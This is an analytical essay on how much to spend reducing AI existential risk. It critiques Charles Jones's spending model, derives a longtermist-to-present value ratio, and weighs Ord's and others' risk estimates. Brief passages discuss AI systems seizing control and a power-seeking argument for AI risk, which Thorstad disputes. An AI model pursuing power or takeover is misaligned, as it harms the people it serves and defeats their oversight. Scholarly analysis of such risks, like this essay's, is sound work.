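In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the value of a statistical life to AI. He begins with a comparison to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in reduced economic activity in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Jones does not claim that this was the right amount. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person.

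In the model, a typical person divides an income y between consumption c and spending on safety x, and chooses x to maximize

u(c) + [1 − δ(x)] × β × L

Here u(c) is the well-being from consumption, δ(x) is the chance of extinction, which falls as x rises, and L is the value of the rest of the person's life. The discount factor β gives less weight to later well-being. People face the risk once, at the end of a period that Jones sets at ten years. If they survive, they need no further safety spending.

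At the best choice, another dollar of safety spending is worth exactly as much as another dollar of consumption. Jones rearranges this condition to give the share of income, s, that should go to safety:

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × (value of life ÷ annual consumption)

The term η is the percentage fall in risk that results from a 1% increase in spending. Annual consumption in the United States is about $56,000 per person, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. With a 1% risk and a low η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

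For the full calculation, Jones assumes that the risk is 1% without any safety spending, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The optimal amount is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Optimal spending falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is halved, or to 5.9% if spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk.

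Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran ten million simulations with values drawn at random, including initial risks between zero and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, where low risk was combined with ineffective spending. Starting from the main assumptions, Jones finds that spending nothing becomes optimal if safety work is five times less effective, or if the initial risk is 0.1%.

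But these percentages are too high for the assumptions behind them. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American. It would reduce risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model's risk reduction comes from ten years of spending, but its value of life is measured in single years of consumption. In ten-year units, a life is worth 18 periods of consumption rather than 180. With that correction, optimal spending is zero at a 1% risk and would be zero in most of the simulations too.

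The model's results still apply at higher levels of risk. The value of life and the initial risk enter the solution only as a product, so dividing either by ten has the same effect. The figure of 15.8% is therefore correct for an AI risk of 10%, and 8.3% for a risk of 5%. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, safety spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%.

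In Gilson's (2026) article for Stanford's business school, Jones recommends spending at least 1% of GDP on AI safety, or more than $310 billion a year. On the corrected figures, spending that much is justified only if the risk is at least about 2.6%. People who care only about those already alive can therefore have good reason to spend very large sums on AI safety, but only if they think the risk is at least a few percent and the money would reduce it substantially.

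### Future generations and other dangers in the model

Jones's main results give no weight to people born later. To include them, Jones adds W_F, the value of future generations, to L, so that extinction destroys L + W_F. The rest of the model stays the same.

As an example of modest altruism, Jones counts one future population as large as the present one. Its members would lose their whole lives if humanity died out, whereas the average American is about 40 and would lose only the second half, so Jones values each future life at 2L. This triples the total at stake, giving a value ratio of 3, and raises optimal spending in Jones's main case from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. A longtermist would choose a far larger W_F. Jones does not try to settle its size, which raises philosophical questions and questions about how long humanity will last.

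Other extinction risks are included in the discount factor β, because a person saved from AI might still die in another catastrophe. Jones expects them to make little difference, citing Ord's view that they are small. Even large risks would make little difference for people alive today, since a background extinction risk of 20% per century would lower an average of 40 remaining years only to about 38.

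High background risk therefore brings the two valuations together almost entirely by shrinking W_F, while L stays nearly the same.

### Whether governments value extinction this way

Actual spending on extinction risks is much lower than these calculations would justify. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), a discussion of Jones's paper, examines asteroid defence. Like an AI catastrophe, an asteroid could kill everyone, and a country that prevents the collision also protects the rest of the world.

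NASA began serious work on deflecting asteroids in 2015 and changed the path of a harmless one in 2022. Chevalier estimates that the programme cost about $3 billion and lowered the chance of an asteroid destroying the United States over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. In a population of 340 million, that saves about 4,000 lives in expectation, at around $0.75 million each. Jones's benchmark, adjusted for the ten years before the risk arrives, is $7.5 million per life.

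The estimate is rough. Chevalier notes that it would be higher if further spending brought smaller gains than the first few billion dollars, or if the total included the continuing cost of watching the sky. It would be lower if people alive today benefited from the programme for more than ten years. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing.

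Low spending doesn't show that people place a low value on survival. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence, and 60% wanted it to be the agency's highest priority. Spending may be low because the public finds very small probabilities hard to judge, and because each government hopes another will pay. Both problems could be worse for AI, because its risk is harder to estimate and countries profit from developing it quickly.

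Another possibility is that people do not regard extinction as the sum of eight billion separate deaths. The economist Danial Lashkari raises the same question in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* The value of a statistical life comes from choices about small risks to individuals, in a world that goes on without them. Evidence from wages therefore cannot settle whether people would care less about dying if nobody were left to grieve, or much more if their children and everything they had worked for disappeared too.

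Willingness to pay also depends on income, so a dollar total gives more weight to people in rich countries. Measuring in years of life gives everyone equal weight, so it is the better way to compare present people with future ones.

### If AI could greatly extend life

The estimates so far assume that people who survive the AI transition will live about as long as they would have without it. If advanced AI leads to much better medicine, people alive today may be able to live far longer, and an AI catastrophe would then mean losing many more years of life.

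Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, explains why longer lives matter more than higher incomes. Suppose AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. Under standard assumptions about how quickly extra consumption loses its value, the AI is worth running for only 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%. Americans already value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption, so they have a lot to lose and relatively little to gain from becoming richer. If extra consumption loses its value more slowly, the same calculation can justify running the AI for 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction.

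Reductions in mortality do not lose their value in this way, because they are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units" as existential risk. If AI halved the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy would double from 100 years to 200. Someone who wanted only to maximize expected lifespan would accept up to a 50% chance of immediate death in return. If that person discounted future years at 1% a year, the limit would be 25%. Jones also gives a figure of about 25% in slides from August 2025, compared with 2% or less when AI only raises consumption.

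Bostrom considers a much larger extension. If medicine kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. People now have an average of 40 years left, so launching superintelligence would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance of immediate extinction was below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom offers this as a first step that leaves out many considerations, including the option of waiting until AI is safer, and not as a policy recommendation.

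Much longer lives would make safety work far more valuable to people alive today. If success means 1,400 years of life, removing one percentage point of extinction risk is worth 14 years per person, compared with about five months if success means 40 years. Even a one-in-ten chance of living 1,400 years would raise the average from 40 years to 176, making the same risk reduction more than four times as valuable.

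Background extinction risk matters much more to people with such long lives. At 20% per century, life expectancy would be about 340 years rather than 1,400, because another catastrophe would probably kill them before anything else did. A one-percentage-point risk reduction would then be worth 27 billion years of life to people alive today, compared with the longtermist estimate of 40 billion at the same level of background risk. The two valuations are close because people now alive would live through much of the future that humanity could expect to have.

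### The cost of delay

People alive today also lose more by waiting for AI if it would extend their lives. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. If successful AI would have given them centuries more life, a year's delay harms the present population about as much as adding 0.8 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Waiting a year is worthwhile for people alive today only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than that.

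Bostrom calculates the best delay under many combinations of initial risk and safety progress, and most of the delays are less than ten years. An early launch is favoured when safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the risk soon becomes small. The best delay is longer if people care less about years in the distant future, or if they value the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth. In many scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely, while researchers study the finished system.

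Bostrom's basic model probably overstates the harm of waiting. It uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives an average of 40 remaining years of life. This is about three times the actual rate, because most people alive today will die several decades from now. With realistic death rates, fewer people would die during a short delay and miss the benefits, so somewhat longer pauses would be justified.

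The costs and benefits also differ between people. Someone who is old or seriously ill may not survive a ten-year pause, while a healthy 20-year-old almost certainly will and would gain from the lower risk. Many people also care about their children or parents, and Bostrom thinks these concerns might roughly balance out.

Safety research that does not slow AI down avoids this conflict because it protects the longer lives without postponing them. But Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing AI risk would also affect how AI develops. The present-person value of those measures is the years of life that the lower risk saves, minus the years people lose by waiting.

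## The ratio between the two valuations at different levels of risk

Comparing the two valuations requires knowing how fast individual people die and how likely humanity is to go extinct each year. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) puts both rates into one economic model. It uses the model to study impatience, but the model also gives the ratio between the two valuations at any level of risk.

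### Discount rates for a person and a dynasty

In the model, everyone has the same chance m of dying in a given year, at any age, and humanity has a chance M of going extinct that year. A person will be alive in t years only if they escape both dangers every year, which has probability (1 − m)^t × (1 − M)^t. For small rates, this is approximately the same as discounting the future at m + M a year. Someone who cares only about their own life has no reason to distinguish between the two risks, since they would die in either case.

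Now suppose the person cares equally about every member of a dynasty, which could be a family line or a whole nation. If births replace deaths, the dynasty keeps its size for as long as humanity exists, so one member's death doesn't reduce the total. Only extinction ends the dynasty, so the discount rate is M alone. Growiec and Prettner describe reproduction as a hedge against individual death. It can't hedge against extinction, which leaves nobody to have children.

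The paper also considers a case in between, based on Richard Dawkins's idea of the "selfish gene". A child carries only half of a parent's genes, so a birth only partly makes up for a death. In a population of constant size, the discount rate is then M + (1 − α)m, where α is the share of a death that a birth makes good. If α is one half, a person who valued descendants in this way would value avoiding extinction less than twice as much as a selfish person, however low M was. The enormous gap therefore comes from caring just as much about distant strangers, not from a concern for one's own descendants that fades with each generation.

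### The formula and its results

Humanity's expected future is 1/M years, and by the same rule a person alive today can expect 1/(m + M) more years. Growiec and Prettner do not compare these two totals, but with a constant population, dividing one by the other gives the value ratio:

(1/M) ÷ (1/(m + M)) = 1 + m/M

A programme that lowers the chance of immediate extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of the total value under each valuation, so the ratio between the two is the same however large the reduction is.

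An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to m = 2.5% a year. A per-century risk of r corresponds to M = −ln(1 − r)/100.

| Per-century risk | M, per year | Humanity's expected future, years | Expected remaining life today, years | Value ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69% | 144 | 31 | 4.6 |
| 20% | 0.22% | 448 | 37 | 12 |
| One in six | 0.18% | 548 | 37 | 15 |
| 1% | 0.010% | 9,950 | 40 | 250 |
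| 0.1% | 0.0010% | 99,950 | 40 | 2,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.00010% | 1 million | 40 | 25,000 |

At 20% risk per century, the century model gives almost the same answer as the table. The four centuries in *High risk, low reward* become 450 years if the century in which extinction occurs counts as half complete, and the table gives 448. The earlier estimate that the ratio is roughly a dozen used the uncorrected four centuries, but it assumed a future population of ten billion rather than eight billion, which happens to make up for the missing 50 years.

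A constant death rate is unrealistic, but the assumption makes little difference. At 20% risk, it gives a ratio of 12.2, compared with 11.9 if remaining lifetimes are spread evenly between zero and 80 years, as before. The average remaining lifetime matters more than the spread, and with the 32.5 years that *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* uses, the ratio is 15.

### What convergence means

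As the per-century risk rises from 0.01% to 20%, the longtermist value falls by a factor of more than 2,000, while the present-person value falls by about 8%. The two valuations converge because the longtermist value falls. As long as M is much smaller than m, dividing the risk by ten multiplies the ratio by about ten.

The formula puts the ratio below 100 when per-century risk is above about 2.5%, and below 10 when it is above about 24%. The ratio falls to 2 only when M equals m, at a risk of about 92% per century. Humanity could then expect to last another 40 years, which is also how long the average person would live if extinction were impossible. Half of the years of life at stake would still belong to people not yet born.

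Writers on existential risk usually discuss levels between one in six and one in five, where the gap is therefore a little more than tenfold. The ratio gets much closer to 1 only if the risk is extreme or m is much lower. For example, if people alive today could expect to live 1,400 years, the ratio at 20% risk would be only 1.3.

These figures are for a catastrophe that would happen now. For one that would happen in five years, the ratio at 20% risk would be about 14.

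### If the population grows or shrinks

Growiec and Prettner allow the dynasty to change size. If the dynasty grows at a rate of n a year, its discount rate is M − n, and the value ratio becomes (m + M)/(M − n). The ratio rises with n and becomes infinite once n reaches M. A shrinking population has the same effect as additional extinction risk. If the population fell by 0.5% every year from now on, the ratio at 20% risk would be just under 4.

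The United Nations (2024) expects the population to rise from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall slightly by 2100. Projections beyond 2100 are rarer. *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, 2026) describes new projections to 2300 by the demographer Samir KC. In the central scenario, the population falls by 58% after 2100, to about 4.2 billion. Across four scenarios, it ranges from about one billion to more than 15 billion.

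On the central path, the value ratio at 20% risk is about 9 if the population levels off at 4.2 billion in 2300, and between 6 and 7 if it keeps shrinking by about half a percent a year. The difference is modest because, at this level of risk, humanity has only about an even chance of reaching 2300.

Low fertility matters far more when extinction risk is low. In *Long-term population projections*, Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024) project about 26 billion future births if fertility stays too low to replace each generation, and assume that life expectancy eventually reaches 100 years. Even if all 26 billion people lived that long and extinction risk were zero, the value ratio would be only about 9.

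Whether and when fertility recovers matters much more than the exact fertility rate. Geruso and Spears (2023) find in *With a Whimper* that if women have a long-run average of anywhere from 1.0 to 1.8 children, between 14% and 23% of all human lives are still to come. In the projections by Spears and colleagues, the population settles at about eight billion if the recovery begins in 2125, but at two to four billion if it begins in 2175. At low extinction risk, this fifty-year delay would cut the value ratio by between half and three quarters.

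Geruso and Spears cite a forecast that gives a 90% chance of fertility still being below replacement in 2300. But the other 10% has a large effect on the expected value. If it led to a stable population of eight billion, with extinction risk at 0.1% per century, the value ratio would be about 260, which is a tenth of the figure in the table but nearly thirty times the figure for permanent decline. Low fertility is therefore a good reason to lower the ratio when extinction risk is low, but it limits the ratio to single digits only if one is nearly certain that fertility will never recover.

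Extinction risk may also depend on population size. Geruso and Spears worry that a population of a few million or a few hundred million could die out in a disaster that a larger one would survive. M would then rise as the population fell, lowering the ratio further. Digital minds or settlement beyond Earth would raise the ratio, possibly by a very large factor.

Someone who cares about average rather than total well-being at any given time can ignore all these projections. Growiec and Prettner show that this person's discount rate stays at M whether the population grows or shrinks.

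### Ordinary life-saving has a long-run value too

Suppose the number of children each person has doesn't depend on how many other people have died. A child saved from malaria may then grow up and have children who would not otherwise have existed, and on average the population stays slightly larger for as long as humanity survives. For a longtermist, saving the child is also worth about 1 + m/M times its present-person value.

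Whether a population recovers from a disaster depends on how birth rates respond to the loss. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?* compares three standard models of fertility. If culture determines family size, a population halved by a disaster remains half as large as it would have been. In the Barro-Becker model, parents weigh the pleasure of having children against the time and income they give up. Labour is scarce after a disaster and wages are high, so parents give up more income when they spend time on children. In one calibration, this makes the population loss larger in the long run if the disaster kills more than about 13% of people. The population recovers fully only in the Malthusian model, where natural resources limit its size.

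The value ratio shows how much more a longtermist values the safety programme than someone who counts only people alive today. If the Malthusian model no longer applies, the ratio doesn't show how much better a longtermist would consider AI safety than malaria prevention, because much the same multiplier may apply to both.

### The value of each year

The formula assumes that a year of life is equally good whenever somebody lives it. If people's lives get steadily better, the ratio goes up, because future generations enjoy most of the improvement. At 20% risk, if well-being rose by only 0.1% a year, the ratio would increase from 12 to 21. Falling living standards would lower the ratio, and Geruso and Spears think a much smaller population might be unable to sustain a complex modern economy.

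Counting every death equally, regardless of age, gives a lower ratio than counting years of life lost, because a person alive today would lose only about half a lifetime, while a future person would lose a whole one. The ratio at 20% risk is then about 7.

Discounting later years simply because they come later has a much larger effect. *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, uses a formula for social welfare that has a discount rate and a separate term for humanity's survival. With a discount rate of ρ, the value ratio becomes 1 + m/(M + ρ). The ratio is about 1.8 at a rate of 3% and 1.5 at 5%. It stays at these levels even if extinction risk is zero, because discounting removes nearly all the value of the distant future.

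Leigh says that economists often use discount rates of 3% to 5%, which make sense for income but lead to strange results for lives. At 5%, Christopher Columbus would count for more than all eight billion people alive today. Longtermist value excludes such discounting by definition. But an institution that applied its usual discount rate to future lives would find almost no gap between the two valuations at any level of extinction risk.

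### Whether higher risk weakens the incentive to prevent extinction

In Growiec and Prettner's model, M is part of every discount rate, so people who come to believe that extinction is more likely should become more impatient. For a selfish person, the effect is the same as learning of an illness that raises the annual risk of death by the same amount. For someone who also cares about later generations, extinction risk has a larger effect than the illness, because births cannot make up for extinction. Impatient people invest less in the distant future, including in preventing extinction. Growiec and Prettner therefore think that acknowledging the danger could make people less willing to reduce it.

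This doesn't follow if the danger is temporary. If people learn that the AI transition is riskier than they thought but still expect low risk afterwards, the future they could save is as long as before. As in the earlier formulas, reducing AI risk by one percentage point is then worth as much as before, and reducing it by a given fraction is worth more.

If the higher risk is permanent, its effect depends on the kind of measure and on whose lives are counted. The table compares background risks of 1% and 20% per century. Values are in years of life per person now alive and assume a constant population.

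| Measure | Longtermist value at 1% | Longtermist value at 20% | Present-person value at 1% | Present-person value at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One percentage point off the chance of immediate extinction | 99 | 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 10% relative cut in background risk for one year | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.008 |
| 10% relative cut in background risk forever | 1,100 | 50 | 0.016 | 0.30 |

For a longtermist, the paradox holds in the first and last rows, where the value falls about 22-fold as the risk rises. For people who count only the present population, the value in the first row barely changes, and relative cuts in risk become about twenty times more valuable. High permanent risk can therefore reduce longtermists' interest in safety work while increasing everyone else's.

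The formula 1 + m/M applies only to one-off reductions in risk, so it does not cover the permanent cut in the last row. For that cut, made at 20% risk, the longtermist value is about 160 times the present-person value, because most of the benefit comes after everyone now alive has died.

Growiec and Prettner allow one exception: people might support a measure if they believed it would lower the risk, because they would then also expect a longer future. This exception can apply widely. A measure that permanently lowered extinction risk to 0.1% per century would add about 90,000 years to humanity's expected future if the risk had been 1%, and about 99,500 if it had been 20%. The measure is therefore slightly more valuable when the initial risk is higher. The incentive weakens when a measure removes only part of the risk.

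*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026), by the same two economists, reaches a much less pessimistic conclusion about AI. In it, a planner acting for all of humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, even if its probability were low. If the risk could not be eliminated, the planner might prefer not to develop AI at all. The two papers are compatible because the planner faces a particular danger that spending can reduce, whereas the paradox concerns danger that remains.

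The paradox is a weak explanation of why governments spend so little on preventing extinction. Growiec and Prettner cite an average discount rate of about 33% a year in experiments, while macroeconomic models typically use about 5%. A permanent extinction risk of 20% per century would add only 0.22 percentage points to either. Growiec and Prettner also say that policymakers currently act as if extinction risk were close to zero. If so, impatience caused by acknowledging the risk cannot be holding spending down.

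*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) suggests another explanation. If humanity has a 50% chance of surviving one danger and a 90% chance of surviving another, it has a 45% chance of surviving both. Adding one percentage point to the first chance raises the total to 45.9%, while adding it to the second raises it only to 45.5%. If a percentage point costs the same either way, money should therefore go to the greater danger first. In the study, 2,072 participants divided money between several dangers. They responded sensibly to how much an investment would reduce each risk, but gave too little to the dangers that humanity was less likely to survive, even when the researchers described the problem in terms of survival.

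## Which risk estimates belong in the calculation

The value ratio, 1 + m/M, depends on M, the extinction rate in later centuries. Nearly all published estimates of extinction risk are for the present century. Using one of them for M assumes that later centuries will be about as dangerous as this one, an assumption that needs its own evidence.

A risk estimate for a single period could describe either a one-off risk or a recurring one. A patient who has a one-in-six chance of dying in an operation may live safely for decades afterwards, but someone whose job carries a one-in-six chance of death every year can expect to survive only about five years. M should include only recurring risks and one-off risks that humanity will not face until later centuries.

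### What Ord's one in six contains

Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* cover the hundred years from 2020 and are for existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* discusses the separate figures behind his total of one in six.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI that is not aligned with human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
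| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers, including nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural events | 1 in 10,000 |

If AI is a one-off danger, the risk estimate for later centuries should exclude its 10%. Shulman and Thornley note that each of Ord's estimates assumes no other catastrophe happens first, so the chances of survival multiply. Dividing the overall chance of survival, 5/6, by the 9/10 chance of surviving AI gives a 92.6% chance of surviving everything else. The remaining risk is therefore about 7.4% per century, or 0.077% a year, and the value ratio is about 33. Combining Ord's separate estimates for the other risks gives a slightly higher figure, 8.7%, and a ratio of 28.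 Counting only natural risks, at 1 in 10,000 per century, gives a ratio of 25,000.

Using the full one-in-six risk gives a ratio of 15, and removing AI roughly doubles it to 33. Also removing engineered pandemics and the other human-made dangers raises it to 25,000. Unforeseen dangers are especially hard to treat as one-off, because any century can produce technologies that nobody predicted. If they were the only risk that recurred, at 1 in 30 per century, the ratio would be about 75.

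Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If the estimates for all risks other than AI were wrong in the same direction, the ratio could be anywhere from 12 to 98. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* suggests that even this range may be too narrow, because the order of magnitude is uncertain for many of these risks.

The scope of the AI figure is also unclear. Ord mainly describes an AI system seizing control, but also mentions deliberate misuse and a gradual transfer of power to AI. A takeover might be a danger mainly during the AI transition, but people could misuse powerful AI in any century. Subtracting the whole 10% may therefore remove some recurring risk.

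Ord's 10% estimate for AI risk is the product of a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does. Recent forecasts give a much higher chance of arrival this century. If arrival were certain, the same method would give an AI risk of 20% and a total risk of about 26%. Putting that total into the formula would lower the ratio from 15 to 9, even though earlier AI is no evidence that later centuries are more dangerous. Earlier AI may even make those centuries safer, because the AI transition could no longer happen then.

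### Surveys and forecasting tournaments

The usual example of 20% per century is close to the result of an informal survey at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports that participants' median best guess at the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19%, or about 20.5% over a full century. The medians for particular causes included 5% each for superintelligent AI and nanotechnology weapons, 4% for all wars, 2% for an engineered pandemic and 0.05% for a natural one. Excluding the risk from AI raises the ratio between the two valuations only from 12 to 15.

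Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and they warn that several cognitive biases probably affected the rest. The ranking of dangers has also changed. Twelve years later, Ord included nanotechnology in a group of five dangers with a combined risk of only 2%.

Estimates above 20% often concern something broader than extinction. For example, *High risk, low reward* mentions the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate of a 50% chance that civilization will collapse by 2100.

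The survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, with medians of 5% and 10%, covers only risk from AI. The research group AI Impacts ran it in 2023 among people who had published at leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, only one of the four versions of the question produced the 10% median. Some versions covered the next hundred years and others had no time limit. Respondents estimated the chance of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes this framing for encouraging the idea that AI is an existential threat. Even if the 5% is a good measure of AI risk, it belongs in M only to the extent that the danger recurs.

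In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people, including subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), forecast risks and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The superforecasters' figure more than quadrupled when they assumed that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070.

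These two answers differ by a factor of eight, and the tournament gives little reason to prefer either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 questions that could be checked by mid-2025. Accuracy over three years is also weak evidence of accuracy about 2100.

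The newest estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June. The survey covered catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. In a scenario where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. In a scenario where AI remains only a capable assistant, the median expert's estimates were 0.08%, 1% and 2%.

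We can use the three dates to estimate how the risk changes over time. In the rapid scenario, the annual risk is about 0.2% between 2030 and 2050 and 0.11% between 2050 and 2100. It also roughly halves after 2050 in the slow scenario. This rough calculation from medians suggests that experts expect the danger from AI to decline but not disappear. A purely one-off risk would fall to zero once the transition was over.

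The same experts gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 in the rapid scenario, which leaves about 6% for causes other than AI. These figures are too high to use as extinction risks, because humanity could lose a tenth of its population and recover. Asking about permanent collapse or disempowerment is less of a problem for M, because either could destroy most of the future's value.

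*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects the use of such forecasts altogether. The value ratio avoids part of this objection because it does not depend on the present level of AI risk. But calculating M requires a forecast for many centuries, for which the evidence is even weaker.

### Natural risk and humanity's survival record

Natural risk is the only part of M with a long record. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates upper limits on this risk from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a constant annual extinction rate of 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so the true rate is probably below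 that too. The record of the whole genus *Homo*, which goes back about two million years, lowers this second limit to 1 in 870,000.

These limits correspond to about 0.7%, 0.11% and 0.011% per century. If nature were the only danger in later centuries, the value ratio would be at least 350, 2,200 and 22,000 respectively. The last figure is close to the result from Ord's estimate.

People can study this record only because their ancestors survived, which could make the risk look lower than it was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for this bias using several models of how long a species takes to develop science. If extinction had been very likely, most of the few species that developed science would have done so after a short history, so a long history is still evidence of low risk. In their simplest model, correcting for the bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two. The bias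 becomes severe only if developing science almost always takes close to 200,000 years, which they consider implausible. The limits also fit the fossil record, in which *Homo erectus* lasted for more than 1.7 million years.

But the method works only for dangers that have stayed the same or declined. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis, when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, his estimate implies an extinction risk that year more than four times their most cautious upper limit.

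Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. Applying the one-in-ten standard to that period excludes only annual extinction risks above about 2.8%, or 94% per century. Even with a risk of 20% per century, humanity would have had an 83% chance of surviving those 81 years. Survival so far is therefore almost no evidence against persistent high risk, and advanced AI has existed for much less time.

### Whether high estimates imply lasting high risk

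Few estimates cover more than the next hundred years. In 1996, the philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction over the next five centuries at 30%. The encyclopedia article *Global catastrophic risk* gives this as around 9% per century, but a constant risk of about 7% per century is enough for a 30% risk over five centuries. At 7%, the ratio is about 36, close to the result from Ord's list without AI. The British government's Stern Review on the economics of climate change (2006) used 0.1% a year, or 9.5% per century, which gives a ratio of 26. The 0.1% was an assumption for setting a discount rate, not a forecast.

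A long-term estimate can also mislead if readers overlook the period it covers. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne) considers the chance that AI destroys humanity over a few thousand years, counting near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as destruction. Humanity survives if technical barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban it, its goals are safe, or people can detect and disable dangerous systems. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the total risk is one in sixteen, or about 6%. Spread over 3,000 years, this is about 0.2% per century, which gives a ratio of about 1,200. Using 6% as the risk in every century would count the same danger thirty times and reduce the ratio to about 40.

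Ord does not expect a one-in-six risk to recur every century. In *The Precipice*, he gives humanity a 50% chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and eventually fulfilling its potential. Since he puts the chance of surviving the next hundred years at five in six, the chance of surviving all later centuries must be about 60%. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, the chance of surviving just three centuries would be about 58%. *Critical review of The Precipice* describes Ord's core thesis as the claim that humanity is in a relatively short period of uniquely high and unsustainable risk.

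A commenter on the forum version of Thorstad's paper noted that his sources for high risk gave estimates for this century, and doubted that the people behind them expected about 20% in every century. Thorstad agreed that many of them expect the danger to pass, and said that one lesson of the paper is that they probably should. An early draft had defined "existential risk pessimism" as a view about this century only, but readers found the repeated references to constant risk clumsy. *High risk, low reward* returns to the narrower definition and treats constant risk as a separate assumption of the model.

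Most people who give high estimates therefore don't say that risk will stay high. Thorstad replies that their reasons may commit them to that view anyway. They think the risk is high because new technologies have unprecedented destructive power. Future technologies will probably be far more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall must explain why humanity will soon learn to manage these dangers.

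This argument applies most directly to engineered pandemics and to the unforeseen and other human-made dangers on Ord's list, which make up nearly all of the risk outside AI. It is weaker for AI if the main worry is that the first systems more capable than humans will seize control, since humanity goes through that stage only once. The argument also doesn't determine M. Another commenter pointed out that even a constant risk of 0.01% per century leaves almost no chance of surviving ten billion years, and considered that absurd. Even a low constant rate is a strong assumption about the distant future.

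Thorstad uses the 20% figure to argue with pessimists on their own terms, but is sceptical of a leading argument for high AI risk. That argument holds that AI systems with many different goals would seek power, because power helps to achieve almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) replies that something can be useful without being worth pursuing by every possible means. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it. Someone who is equally sceptical about the dangers of later technologies should use a low value of M, which makes the ratio large.

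## How a fall in risk after the AI transition restores the gap

To represent the view that today's danger will pass, *High risk, low reward* changes one assumption of the Simple Model so that extinction risk is high for a set number of centuries, then drops permanently to a lower level.

### A dangerous period followed by a safe one

Suppose humanity faces a risk r in each of N dangerous centuries, starting with this one, and a lower risk q in every century after that. Preventing an extinction this century secures this century's value, v, and a chance of each dangerous century still to come. Together these are worth

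v[1 + (1 − r) + … + (1 − r)^(N−1)] = v[1 − (1 − r)^N]/r

It also gives humanity a chance of reaching safety. After surviving this century, humanity must still get through another N − 1 dangerous centuries, which has probability (1 − r)^(N−1). By the Simple Model's formula, the safe future is then worth v(1 − q)/q.

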